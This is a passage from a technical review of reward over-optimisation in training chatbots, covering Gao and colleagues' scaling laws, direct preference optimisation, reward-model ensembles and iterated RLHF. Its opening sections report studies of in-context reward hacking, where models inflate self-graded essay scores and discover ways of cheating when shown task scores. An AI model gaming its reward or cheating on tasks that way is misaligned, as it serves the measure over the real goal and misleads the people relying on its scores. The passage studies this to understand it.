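A model can also optimise during a session by revising its output in response to feedback. If the feedback improves while the true goal suffers, this is called in-context reward hacking. In 2024 Alexander Pan and co-authors had models repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets also became more toxic. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this side effect from the case it studies, in which the score is meant to measure the true goal.

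One experiment used 23 college application essays. One copy of a language model graded an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, a second copy rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Human readers separately graded each version by the same criteria. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's grades rose well above the human grades, and the human grades levelled off and then dipped in the last round. Both sets of grades kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

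A third copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the history gave grades close to the human ones, so the model could judge the essays reasonably well, and the inflation came from the shared conversation. The gap between the grader's grades and the human ones widened when the shared history grew from one earlier round to three. It was no longer statistically significant when the grader and the writer saw different amounts of history. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem.

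In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) showed several OpenAI models their score after each attempt at a task and told them to reflect on it. The models discovered ways of cheating that they almost never used when given a single attempt. The tasks gave top marks only for cheating, so the experiment is better evidence of what the models could find than of how often they would cheat in ordinary use.

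These effects can occur without a fault from training, but training can increase them. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming problems in which the expected outputs of two published tests were swapped, so a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and could revise its program. All six models became less accurate over successive turns. Most often, the models changed a correct program to fit a mistaken reading of the problem.

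Reinforcement learning on multi-turn programming increased the number of such errors from 61 to 196 in one small model and from 229 to 855 in another. The trained models also wrote more correct programs that they could then spoil, but the second model's accuracy on the ordinary problems rose only from 47 to 57 per cent. Adding examples with misleading tests to the training data cut the second model's errors from 855 to 85. The reward was the share of correct hidden tests that a program passed, so the training used no learned reward model. Training with a sound reward can evidently make a model rely too much on feedback if the feedback in training was always right.

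Researchers disagree about whether models really optimise a score within a session. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed models their earlier answers with a numerical reward for each and found that later answers improved, which they took as a form of reinforcement learning. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks in a similar set-up and found that flipping, randomising or removing the rewards hardly changed the improvement. Shuffled or corrupted attempts also worked as well as real ones.

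If Kwon and colleagues are right, some of what looks like optimisation within a session is a response to more text of a certain kind in the input. Their finding applies less to the essay experiment, where the grader gave written advice as well as a number. A user who replies "yes, exactly, go on" also gives feedback in words, and a model can follow it without tracking any score.

### What length alone would produce

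Evidence that more long conversations than short ones go wrong is weaker than it seems. Suppose each turn carries the same risk q of going wrong and a conversation never recovers. The share that have gone wrong by turn n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance of going wrong at each turn, is 2 per cent, about 10 per cent of conversations have gone wrong by turn 5 and 64 per cent by turn 50. At 4 per cent, the figures are about 18 and 87 per cent. In both cases, most long conversations fail because they have more turns in which to go wrong, even though the risk at each turn stays the same.

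To find out whether length itself matters, researchers have to take the conversations still going well just before a given turn and measure what share go wrong at that turn. If this share rises with the turn number, something about later turns makes failure more likely.

Counting failures by turn is not enough to show whether the risk of turning sycophantic grows during a conversation. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, reports that 6, 17, 20, 26 and 31 per cent of the failures fell in the first to fifth replies respectively. A small constant risk would produce similar shares, about 7, 13, 20, 27 and 33 per cent, if a conversation that turns sycophantic stays sycophantic and the count includes every sycophantic reply.

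### What the over-optimisation account predicts

If over-optimisation causes runaway behaviour, a more heavily optimised version of a chatbot should behave worse in long conversations than a less optimised one from the same training run. This applies only after gold reward peaks, since training before that point should help. But the same result could come from covariate shift, or from training that makes a model repetitive, and both can happen with an accurate reward. A useful control would be a second run of the same length with a more accurate reward. If that run produced the same late failures, the reward model would not be the cause.

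If over-optimisation explains the runaway behaviour, the reward model should also have scored that behaviour highly. Researchers with access to the model can check this by using it to score the bad replies and ordinary ones, with the conversation included. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tested a reward based on users' reactions. The phrase "bye, sending love!" was common in messages that had earned a heart, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent when that reward was weighted heavily.

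It is better to score the earliest signs of the behaviour than the final outburst, because training may have rewarded a mild habit that repetition later made extreme. The outburst could then get a low score even though the reward helped cause it. A high score doesn't prove that the reward caused the behaviour, since a model might flatter because it is imitating an effusive user, and a reward model could still score that flattery highly.

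Optimisation should make more difference at later turns than at early ones. In the constant-risk example, doubling the risk from 2 to 4 per cent adds 9 points to the share of failed conversations by turn 5 and 23 points by turn 50, even though the risk per turn doesn't change with length. Researchers should therefore compare the risk at each turn, preferably as odds. In the fawning example, training multiplied the odds by ten throughout, and the gap grew from 8 points to 43 only because the transcript had raised the odds that training multiplied. If the multiplier grows with turn number, d(h) must be growing too, which would point to a reward that favours bad replies more strongly in long conversations, provided that training came close to its optimum there.

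*TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's reply at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single prompt. If the win rate for the end-of-conversation reply is below 50 per cent, the conversation made the reply worse. Repeating the comparison on checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training, would show whether the loss grows with optimisation. Covariate shift could produce the same growth, so this test also needs the control run with a better reward.

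Finally, changing the reward should remove the behaviour, while clearing the conversation should only interrupt it. The second prediction barely helps to tell causes apart, because clearing the conversation removes whatever text brought the fault out, and the fault can return in the next session if it lies anywhere in the weights, including in what the model learned from pretraining. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a maze task in which agents that began with bad examples in their context scored 32.8 when the software clipped the context and 3.1 when it kept a sliding window of recent text. The difference shows how strongly the text affects behaviour, but not where the tendency to follow it came from.

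Changing the reward is more informative, although the result may not be clear-cut. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons to their reward model's training data to discourage the habits they had found. The policy trained against the new reward model developed mostly different habits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes switching from a flawed reward to the gold reward midway through training. The rate of reward hacking fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 training steps, but a separate measure of the tendency to hack barely changed, and hacking quickly returned when the researchers restored the flawed reward.

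Adding a penalty for flattery may well reduce it whatever its cause, just as Chen and colleagues reduced errors that no learned reward had produced. A better test of the cause is to remove the suspected reward signal, leave everything else in training the same, and see whether the behaviour disappears without a penalty.

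## The first measurements of over-optimisation against optimisation strength

If over-optimisation explains runaway behaviour, extra training should make a chatbot worse only once gold reward has passed its peak. Two early OpenAI studies measured how quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. Both judged single replies, so they are evidence about how training changes a policy, not about what happens late in a conversation.

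### What people thought of over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, they ran PPO with KL penalties of different strengths against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 47,000 human comparisons. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

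A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted that people would like them even more, but the labellers liked them less. Eventually, summaries with higher scores tended to be less popular.

Modest reductions in the KL penalty let the policy move much further from its starting point. It ended 3.8 nats away with a coefficient of 0.10, 9.4 nats away with 0.07, and 19 nats away with 0.05. The two models the researchers finally chose, which were trained against later reward models, had moved 14 and 18 nats.

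Stiennon and colleagues also published summaries from a policy that had moved about 250 nats. For a post by a 28-year-old Reddit user in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend followed nearly the same template. Both described something as "negatively effecting" the writer's life, and most of the published examples ended with a plea such as "pls halp". The researchers note that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

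This policy wrote in the same manner whatever the topic, much like a chatbot that has gone wrong, but it did so in its first and only reply. A chatbot this heavily over-optimised would probably seem broken from the first message, so any over-optimisation behind failures late in a long chat must be much milder.

Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to optimise ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. Over-optimisation can therefore happen with imperfect measures that aren't neural networks, and a better measure seems to allow more optimisation before quality falls.

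The researchers' final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 70 per cent of pairs when a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning had written both summaries, and on 62 per cent when the optimised policy had written them. Optimisation may have produced summaries that the reward model judged less reliably. But agreement among labellers also dropped, from about 71 to 60 per cent with a wide margin of error, so the optimised policy's summaries may simply have been harder to tell apart.

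People judged the summaries, so the decline can't be an artefact of a stand-in for human judgement. But human judgements are expensive, and the experiment with different penalties covered only one reward model.

### A large reward model in place of the labellers

It takes many such curves to find out how the peak depends on the size of the reward model or the amount of comparison data. Each point on a curve needs many judgements because the differences in quality are often small. Even 2,400 judgements leave a margin of error of about two percentage points either way on a preference rate. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these judgements by scoring outputs with their fixed gold model from InstructGPT.

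The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers left out two smaller proxies that did little better than guessing. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and had already learned to imitate InstructGPT's human demonstrations.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's replies. The researchers used 90,000 pairs to train the proxies and 10,000 to check them. In each pair, the label always favoured the reply with the higher gold score. The researchers also tried choosing the preferred reply at random, with probabilities that depended on the scores, but the results were noisier.

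They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. An average gold score of 1 therefore means that a policy's replies score one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

The reinforcement learning experiments used PPO with mostly default settings. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps.

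OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a simpler procedure that helps explain the best-of-n formula introduced earlier. If we keep drawing replies until one falls in some chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability under the starting model. Accepting only the top hundredth of replies therefore gives a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 gives only 3.6 nats, because the best of 100 draws quite often falls outside the top hundredth.

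To get the exact figure, give every possible reply a rank u between 0 for the lowest proxy score and 1 for the highest, and assume no ties. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, so its density is 1 throughout. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winning replies, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so

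KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

### Two formulas for gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so d behaves like a distance. In their reinforcement learning runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

They found that two formulas fitted the gold reward R well:

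Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β come from fitting the curve to the data separately for each method. (This β is not the KL coefficient in the training objective, which is also written β.) In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which gold reward rises with distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it is the gold reward at a distance of 1. In both, β sets how quickly gold reward per unit of distance falls. The fall is linear in distance for best-of-n but only logarithmic for reinforcement learning, which makes the later decline in gold reward more gradual.

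The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula predicted the new results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The researchers fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had chosen its form after seeing the later data. It also can't be right close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope but gave much worse predictions at larger distances. A power law also fixes it but adds a parameter, and the best fits were close to the logarithm anyway. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the same formula also fits training without a separate reward model, which gives it some independent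 support.

 That support is limited, because the 2024 paper judged quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's replies to those in a dataset.

Proxy reward kept rising roughly linearly with d, but neither formula predicted it reliably. The growing gap between the two rewards is the part of the apparent improvement that isn't real.

### Where gold reward peaks

Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

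d = α/(2β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting these distances back into the formulas gives the height of the peak, which is α²/(4β) for best-of-n and β · exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

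With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.4, gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.79 near d = 4.5, or about 20 nats.

In the next table, α stays at 1 and β varies. All the coefficients were invented separately for each method, so only rows for the same method are comparable.

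| Method | β | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4 nats | 1.00 | 16 nats |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 25 nats |
| Best-of-n | 0.15 | 11 nats | 1.67 | 44 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 | 55 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 20 nats | 1.79 | 148 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 106 nats | 3.09 | 786 nats |

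Cutting β by a quarter moves the best-of-n peak from 6.25 to 11 nats (β from 0.20 to 0.15), but it moves the reinforcement learning peak from 20 to 106 nats (β from 0.4 to 0.3). A small error in estimating β could therefore lead a developer to stop reinforcement learning far too early or far too late.

Best-of-n is hard to push far enough to lose the whole gain, which with β at 0.20 would require choosing the best of about 200 billion replies. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the coefficients. Since distance grew roughly in proportion to training steps, a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain after about 2,700, if the formula still held that far out.

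The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of against KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward than the other method to reach the same gold reward, but then peaked higher. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human labellers judged summaries from the two methods about equally good when their average proxy rewards were equal.

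### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With the policy and the number of comparisons held fixed, larger proxies were more robust. The coefficient β fell by roughly the same amount each time the proxy doubled in size, and in reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size. With the same α, a smaller β makes the peak later and higher, as the lower half of the table illustrates. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to replies outside the reward model's training data, and suggest that larger reward models handle such replies better.

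To study the effect of the amount of data, the researchers mainly used a proxy with 12 million parameters. More comparisons led to higher gold reward and less over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Larger models didn't need much less data to pass this threshold, but the researchers warn that this finding conflicted with other results inside OpenAI and may be specific to their set-up.

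Training the reward model on new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. A reward model that gives each reply in a pair a 50 per cent chance of winning has a loss of 0.693. On unseen pairs, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Gold reward after optimisation improved substantially with the extra comparisons but not with the extra passes.

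The researchers suspected that reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, however they had reached that loss, but found only weak evidence for this. If this were true, a developer could estimate a reward model's robustness before training a policy against it. Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

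Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since tried to provide one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's mistakes sooner. They trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The larger policy wrote better replies to begin with and gained less from optimisation. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

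One explanation the researchers consider is that this kind of training mostly changes how often a policy gives replies it could already give. A larger policy would then start with a better range of replies without searching any harder for the reward model's errors. The experiment tested only two policy sizes, so it can't rule out a trend that appears in much larger models, but it gives no reason to think that larger chatbots over-optimise sooner.

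### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised proxy reward but not gold reward. They left it out of their other experiments because it widened the gap between the two rewards.

A penalty, like early stopping, can still prevent over-optimisation if training settles before gold reward peaks. But a developer has to choose the strength of the penalty as carefully as the number of training steps, and needs some measure of gold reward to choose either.

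PPO itself limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This also slows the drift from the starting policy, and it seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though the researchers did not know why. Given their caution about training settings, the result on penalties is weak evidence that the penalty in a commercial chatbot does nothing for quality.

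### Training in several rounds

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict how much it would help to collect fresh comparisons during training, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

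The new reward models add βd log k to the gold reward. In the invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round to d = 4.5 gives a gold reward of 1.79, and two rounds covering the same distance would give 3.04.

The researchers did not test this prediction. It also can't hold for many short rounds, because the formula would then imply unlimited gains. Those gains come from the infinite slope at the start of the curve, where the formula is known to be wrong.

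### A synthetic standard and average scores

The gold model and the proxies all had the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have made some of the same mistakes, which could make a proxy appear more robust than it would with human raters. Gao and colleagues give this correlation as a reason their results might not carry over to real raters. The labels were also unusually consistent, whereas human raters often disagree. The researchers did see similar-looking curves with WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, but didn't measure them in the same detail.

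The gold model could be wrong as well. One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with best-of-n replies chosen by the 12-million-parameter proxy:

| n | Reply, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
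| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge, but as n rose the proxy scored a tornado higher. The gold model gave its highest score to the reply chosen from 30,000 draws, which answered with a pothole, though a person would probably call that reply a case of over-optimisation.

Gold reward also goes up and down in this example instead of rising to one peak. The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts, so they can't show whether over-optimisation caused any particular bad reply.

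An average can also hide rare failures. If training improved 99 replies in 100 by one point and made the other worse by 20 points, average gold reward would still rise by 0.79. Runaway behaviour could be such a failure, in which case it might become more common while the average was still improving. Gao and colleagues did not separately measure hostile or unsafe replies, so such replies affected their results only through the gold score.

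The experiments also did not vary the length of a conversation. Their KL divergence describes one reply to one prompt. Over a conversation, the divergences of the separate replies add up, so thirty replies at 20 nats each total 600 nats. But entering 600 nats into the formula would describe a single reply from a far more optimised policy, not the thirtieth reply from this one.

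## Later tests with other training methods and safeguards

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-3-era policies against conventional reward models. Since then, researchers have developed training methods with no separate reward model, reward models that produce written evaluations, and several safeguards against over-optimisation. If over-optimisation explains the behaviour of newer chatbots, gold reward should still rise and then fall under these methods. The experiments below test this on single replies, and some also show what makes gold reward peak earlier or later.

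### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Every policy therefore implies a reward for each reply. The term β log Z cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt, so DPO can adjust the policy until its implied rewards fit the raters' choices.

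Let m be the implied reward of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls from 0.127 at m = 2 to 0.018 at m = 4 and keeps falling, so training can always lower it by increasing m. A variant called IPO uses (m − 1)², which rises from 1 to 9 over the same range, so training pulls m back towards 1. Another variant, SLiC, uses 1 − m until m reaches 1 and zero after that.

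In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested all three methods on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset.

With DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rates rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Win rates also rose and then fell when Gemma 2 2B was trained with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies.

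Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made almost no difference to when gold reward peaked. The two results are compatible because the policy also serves as the reward model in direct training, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust.

The logarithmic formula from the earlier reinforcement learning experiments fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for either formula.

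A decline is surprising here because training never uses a separate reward model to score unfamiliar replies. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the comparisons leaving much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose the starting policy writes replies A and B equally often, one rater prefers A, another prefers B, and nobody has compared reply C with anything. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B equal probabilities, whether it writes each half the time or writes each 1 per cent of the time and C the other 98 per cent. In a toy experiment with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that did not appear in the data.

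"Over-optimisation" is a looser term when applied to direct training, which has no fixed proxy score to track. The researchers measured win rates, which fell as KL divergence grew. The accuracy of the implied rewards couldn't substitute for a proxy score, because it had no clear relationship with win rate among models of the same size. Adding a length penalty didn't remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

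### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but did not determine by how much. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Their model has a large stock of possible replies whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of those replies relevant. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and the starting policy chooses without regard to reward. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

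σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two separate limits. A policy that has moved K nats can't raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than σ√(2K), even if the reward is known exactly. The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and contain no information about the rest. The developer can at best pick the best of those 2pM replies, whose reward is on average no more than σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

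The limits meet at K = log(1 + 2pM). Beyond that budget, extra KL divergence no longer raises the ceiling. With p at 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the figures are:

| Comparisons (M) | KL at which the limits meet | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3 nats | 3.3σ |
| 10,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ |
| 100,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.2 nats | 4.9σ |

Each tenfold increase in data adds 2.3 nats to the budget but raises the ceiling by less than the previous increase did. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about a quarter.

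Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same form. When the budget and the dataset are both very large, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. Both results hold for noisy raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the guarantee for smaller datasets then depends on the amount of noise.

In the construction behind the theorem's guaranteed gain, each reply's proxy score is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy that maximises this score with a larger budget can't do worse on average, so gold reward levels off rather than falling. The paper's warning that a larger budget risks over-optimisation is therefore based on experiments with less ideal proxies, not on the theorem.

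To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The prompts were opening messages from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 test prompts, ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy achieved.

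For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80 per cent for a curve based on √M and 57 per cent for a straight line in M. The √(log M) curve fitted slightly less well, but still well, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

These results clearly show that additional comparisons bring diminishing returns, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when that proxy's labels were noisy. The two curves look much alike because log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6. The square root did fit better for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

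The experiment measured the height of the peak but did not fit a formula for the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the rule for setting the budget remains mostly theoretical. It also used no human raters and trained no policy. To use the rule, a developer would still have to estimate p, which measures how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

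*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of generative reward model on creative writing, where no program can check the answer. One kind reasons before choosing between two stories, and the other gives only a verdict.

Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes deciding the better story in each. On new pairs it agreed with the votes 79 per cent of the time. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its verdicts. They then trained policies with an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and a small judge picks the better one.

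At every size, reasoning judges matched the gold judge's verdicts more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60 to 83 per cent. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

The researchers calculated Elo ratings from pairwise comparisons. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961, while the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that 302-point drop means that the gold judge would prefer the policy's stories at its peak to those at step 460 about 85 per cent of the time. A policy trained by an off-the-shelf reasoning judge was rated higher at the same step, at 542, even though that judge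 was much less accurate.

Raychev and colleagues also found that some reasoning judges saved partway through their own training produced better policies than the finished, more accurate versions.

One reason this can happen is that accuracy measures how often a judge errs, but not whether its errors favour a particular kind of story. A policy cannot consistently exploit a judge that errs at random on 20 per cent of pairs, but it will learn to write melodramatic endings from one that errs on only 5 per cent, always in their favour. The judges' accuracy was also measured on stories by people, which may differ greatly from those of a heavily trained policy.

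The researchers trained the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning and the others by imitation, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training. The ranking also depends on a gold judge, which is also a learned model, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a reward model by its accuracy alone. Gao and colleagues had suspected that reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, and this experiment makes that less likely, at least for judges of different kinds.

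### Combining reward models

An ensemble of reward models is meant to stop a policy from exploiting the errors of any one model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying the random starting values and the order of examples. They combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

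Suppose four models score one reply 1 and the fifth scores it 6, while all five score another reply 1.5. The first reply has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from each mean also puts the second reply ahead, by 1.5 to 0, because the models disagree so much about the first.

The main experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, 44-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Gold reward didn't fall when the researchers used the lowest of the reward models' scores or the variance penalty, even in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies (a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats). Using the mean score did not prevent a decline when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

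With PPO, using the lowest score or the variance penalty made the decline smaller but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it over 3,000 training steps, without a noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to avoid a decline, and its final gold reward was considerably lower.

An ensemble of reward models can only catch errors on which its members disagree. These five shared their training data and pretrained starting model, so they would probably all overrate replies that raters tended to overrate. If raters like flattery, even the lowest of the five scores for a flattering reply may be high.

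### Reweighting comparisons and softening selection

Importance weighting is meant to make old comparisons fit the current policy. It gives a comparison more weight if the current policy π is more likely than the starting policy π₀ to write that pair of replies, and less if it is less likely. The weight is the product of the ratios π(y)/π₀(y) for the two replies.

With importance weighting, a few comparisons soon carry nearly all the weight. If the policy has moved by KL nats, M weighted comparisons are worth at most about M · e^(−2KL) unweighted ones, by a standard calculation. With 100,000 comparisons, that leaves about 13,500 at 1 nat, 250 at 3 nats and fewer than 5 at 5 nats. Importance weighting may therefore delay the decline while the policy is still close to its starting point, but it can't supply information about replies that nobody has compared.

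Softened best-of-n reduces the amount of optimisation. It draws n replies and chooses one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward-model score and a larger β makes the choice more random. If three replies score 1, 2 and 5, and the 5 is too high, ordinary best-of-n always picks the third reply. The softened version picks it 94 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 61 per cent at β = 3. It would also pick an excellent reply less often if the 5 were correct.

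Softer selection only delays the decline, because the reward model still has the same errors and lowering β brings the method back towards ordinary best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues tried the same exponential weighting on their 8,192 replies per prompt. Peak gold reward depended on the number of comparisons in almost the same way as under best-of-n, which suggests that softer selection is no substitute for more data.

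### Early stopping and fresh comparisons

Early stopping avoids the decline but does not raise the peak, which can come early in training. In the experiments on direct training, runs with wide KL budgets did best after training on about a quarter of the data.

Fresh comparisons address the reward model's errors more directly. Gao and colleagues had only predicted the gains from iterated RLHF, in which training runs in several rounds, each with fresh comparisons and a new reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of raters. In each round, they added comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps, mostly with eight random seeds per method.

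In the first round, gold reward collapsed and became negative once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence if each round had restarted from the original fine-tuned policy. The best approach was to train the reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained in the fourth.

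Part of this improvement came from having more comparisons. But training on only the latest round's comparisons, with the same amount of data as in round one, also prevented the collapse. Fresh comparisons therefore seem to help even without more data, though this version had only four seeds.

Replacing the reward model didn't reliably repair a policy that had already gone wrong. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They suggest that earlier training had left the policy's replies with too little variety. Starting each round from a blend of old and new policies worked better but didn't repair the worst runs, so a developer who plans to collect fresh comparisons still has good reason to stop each round early.

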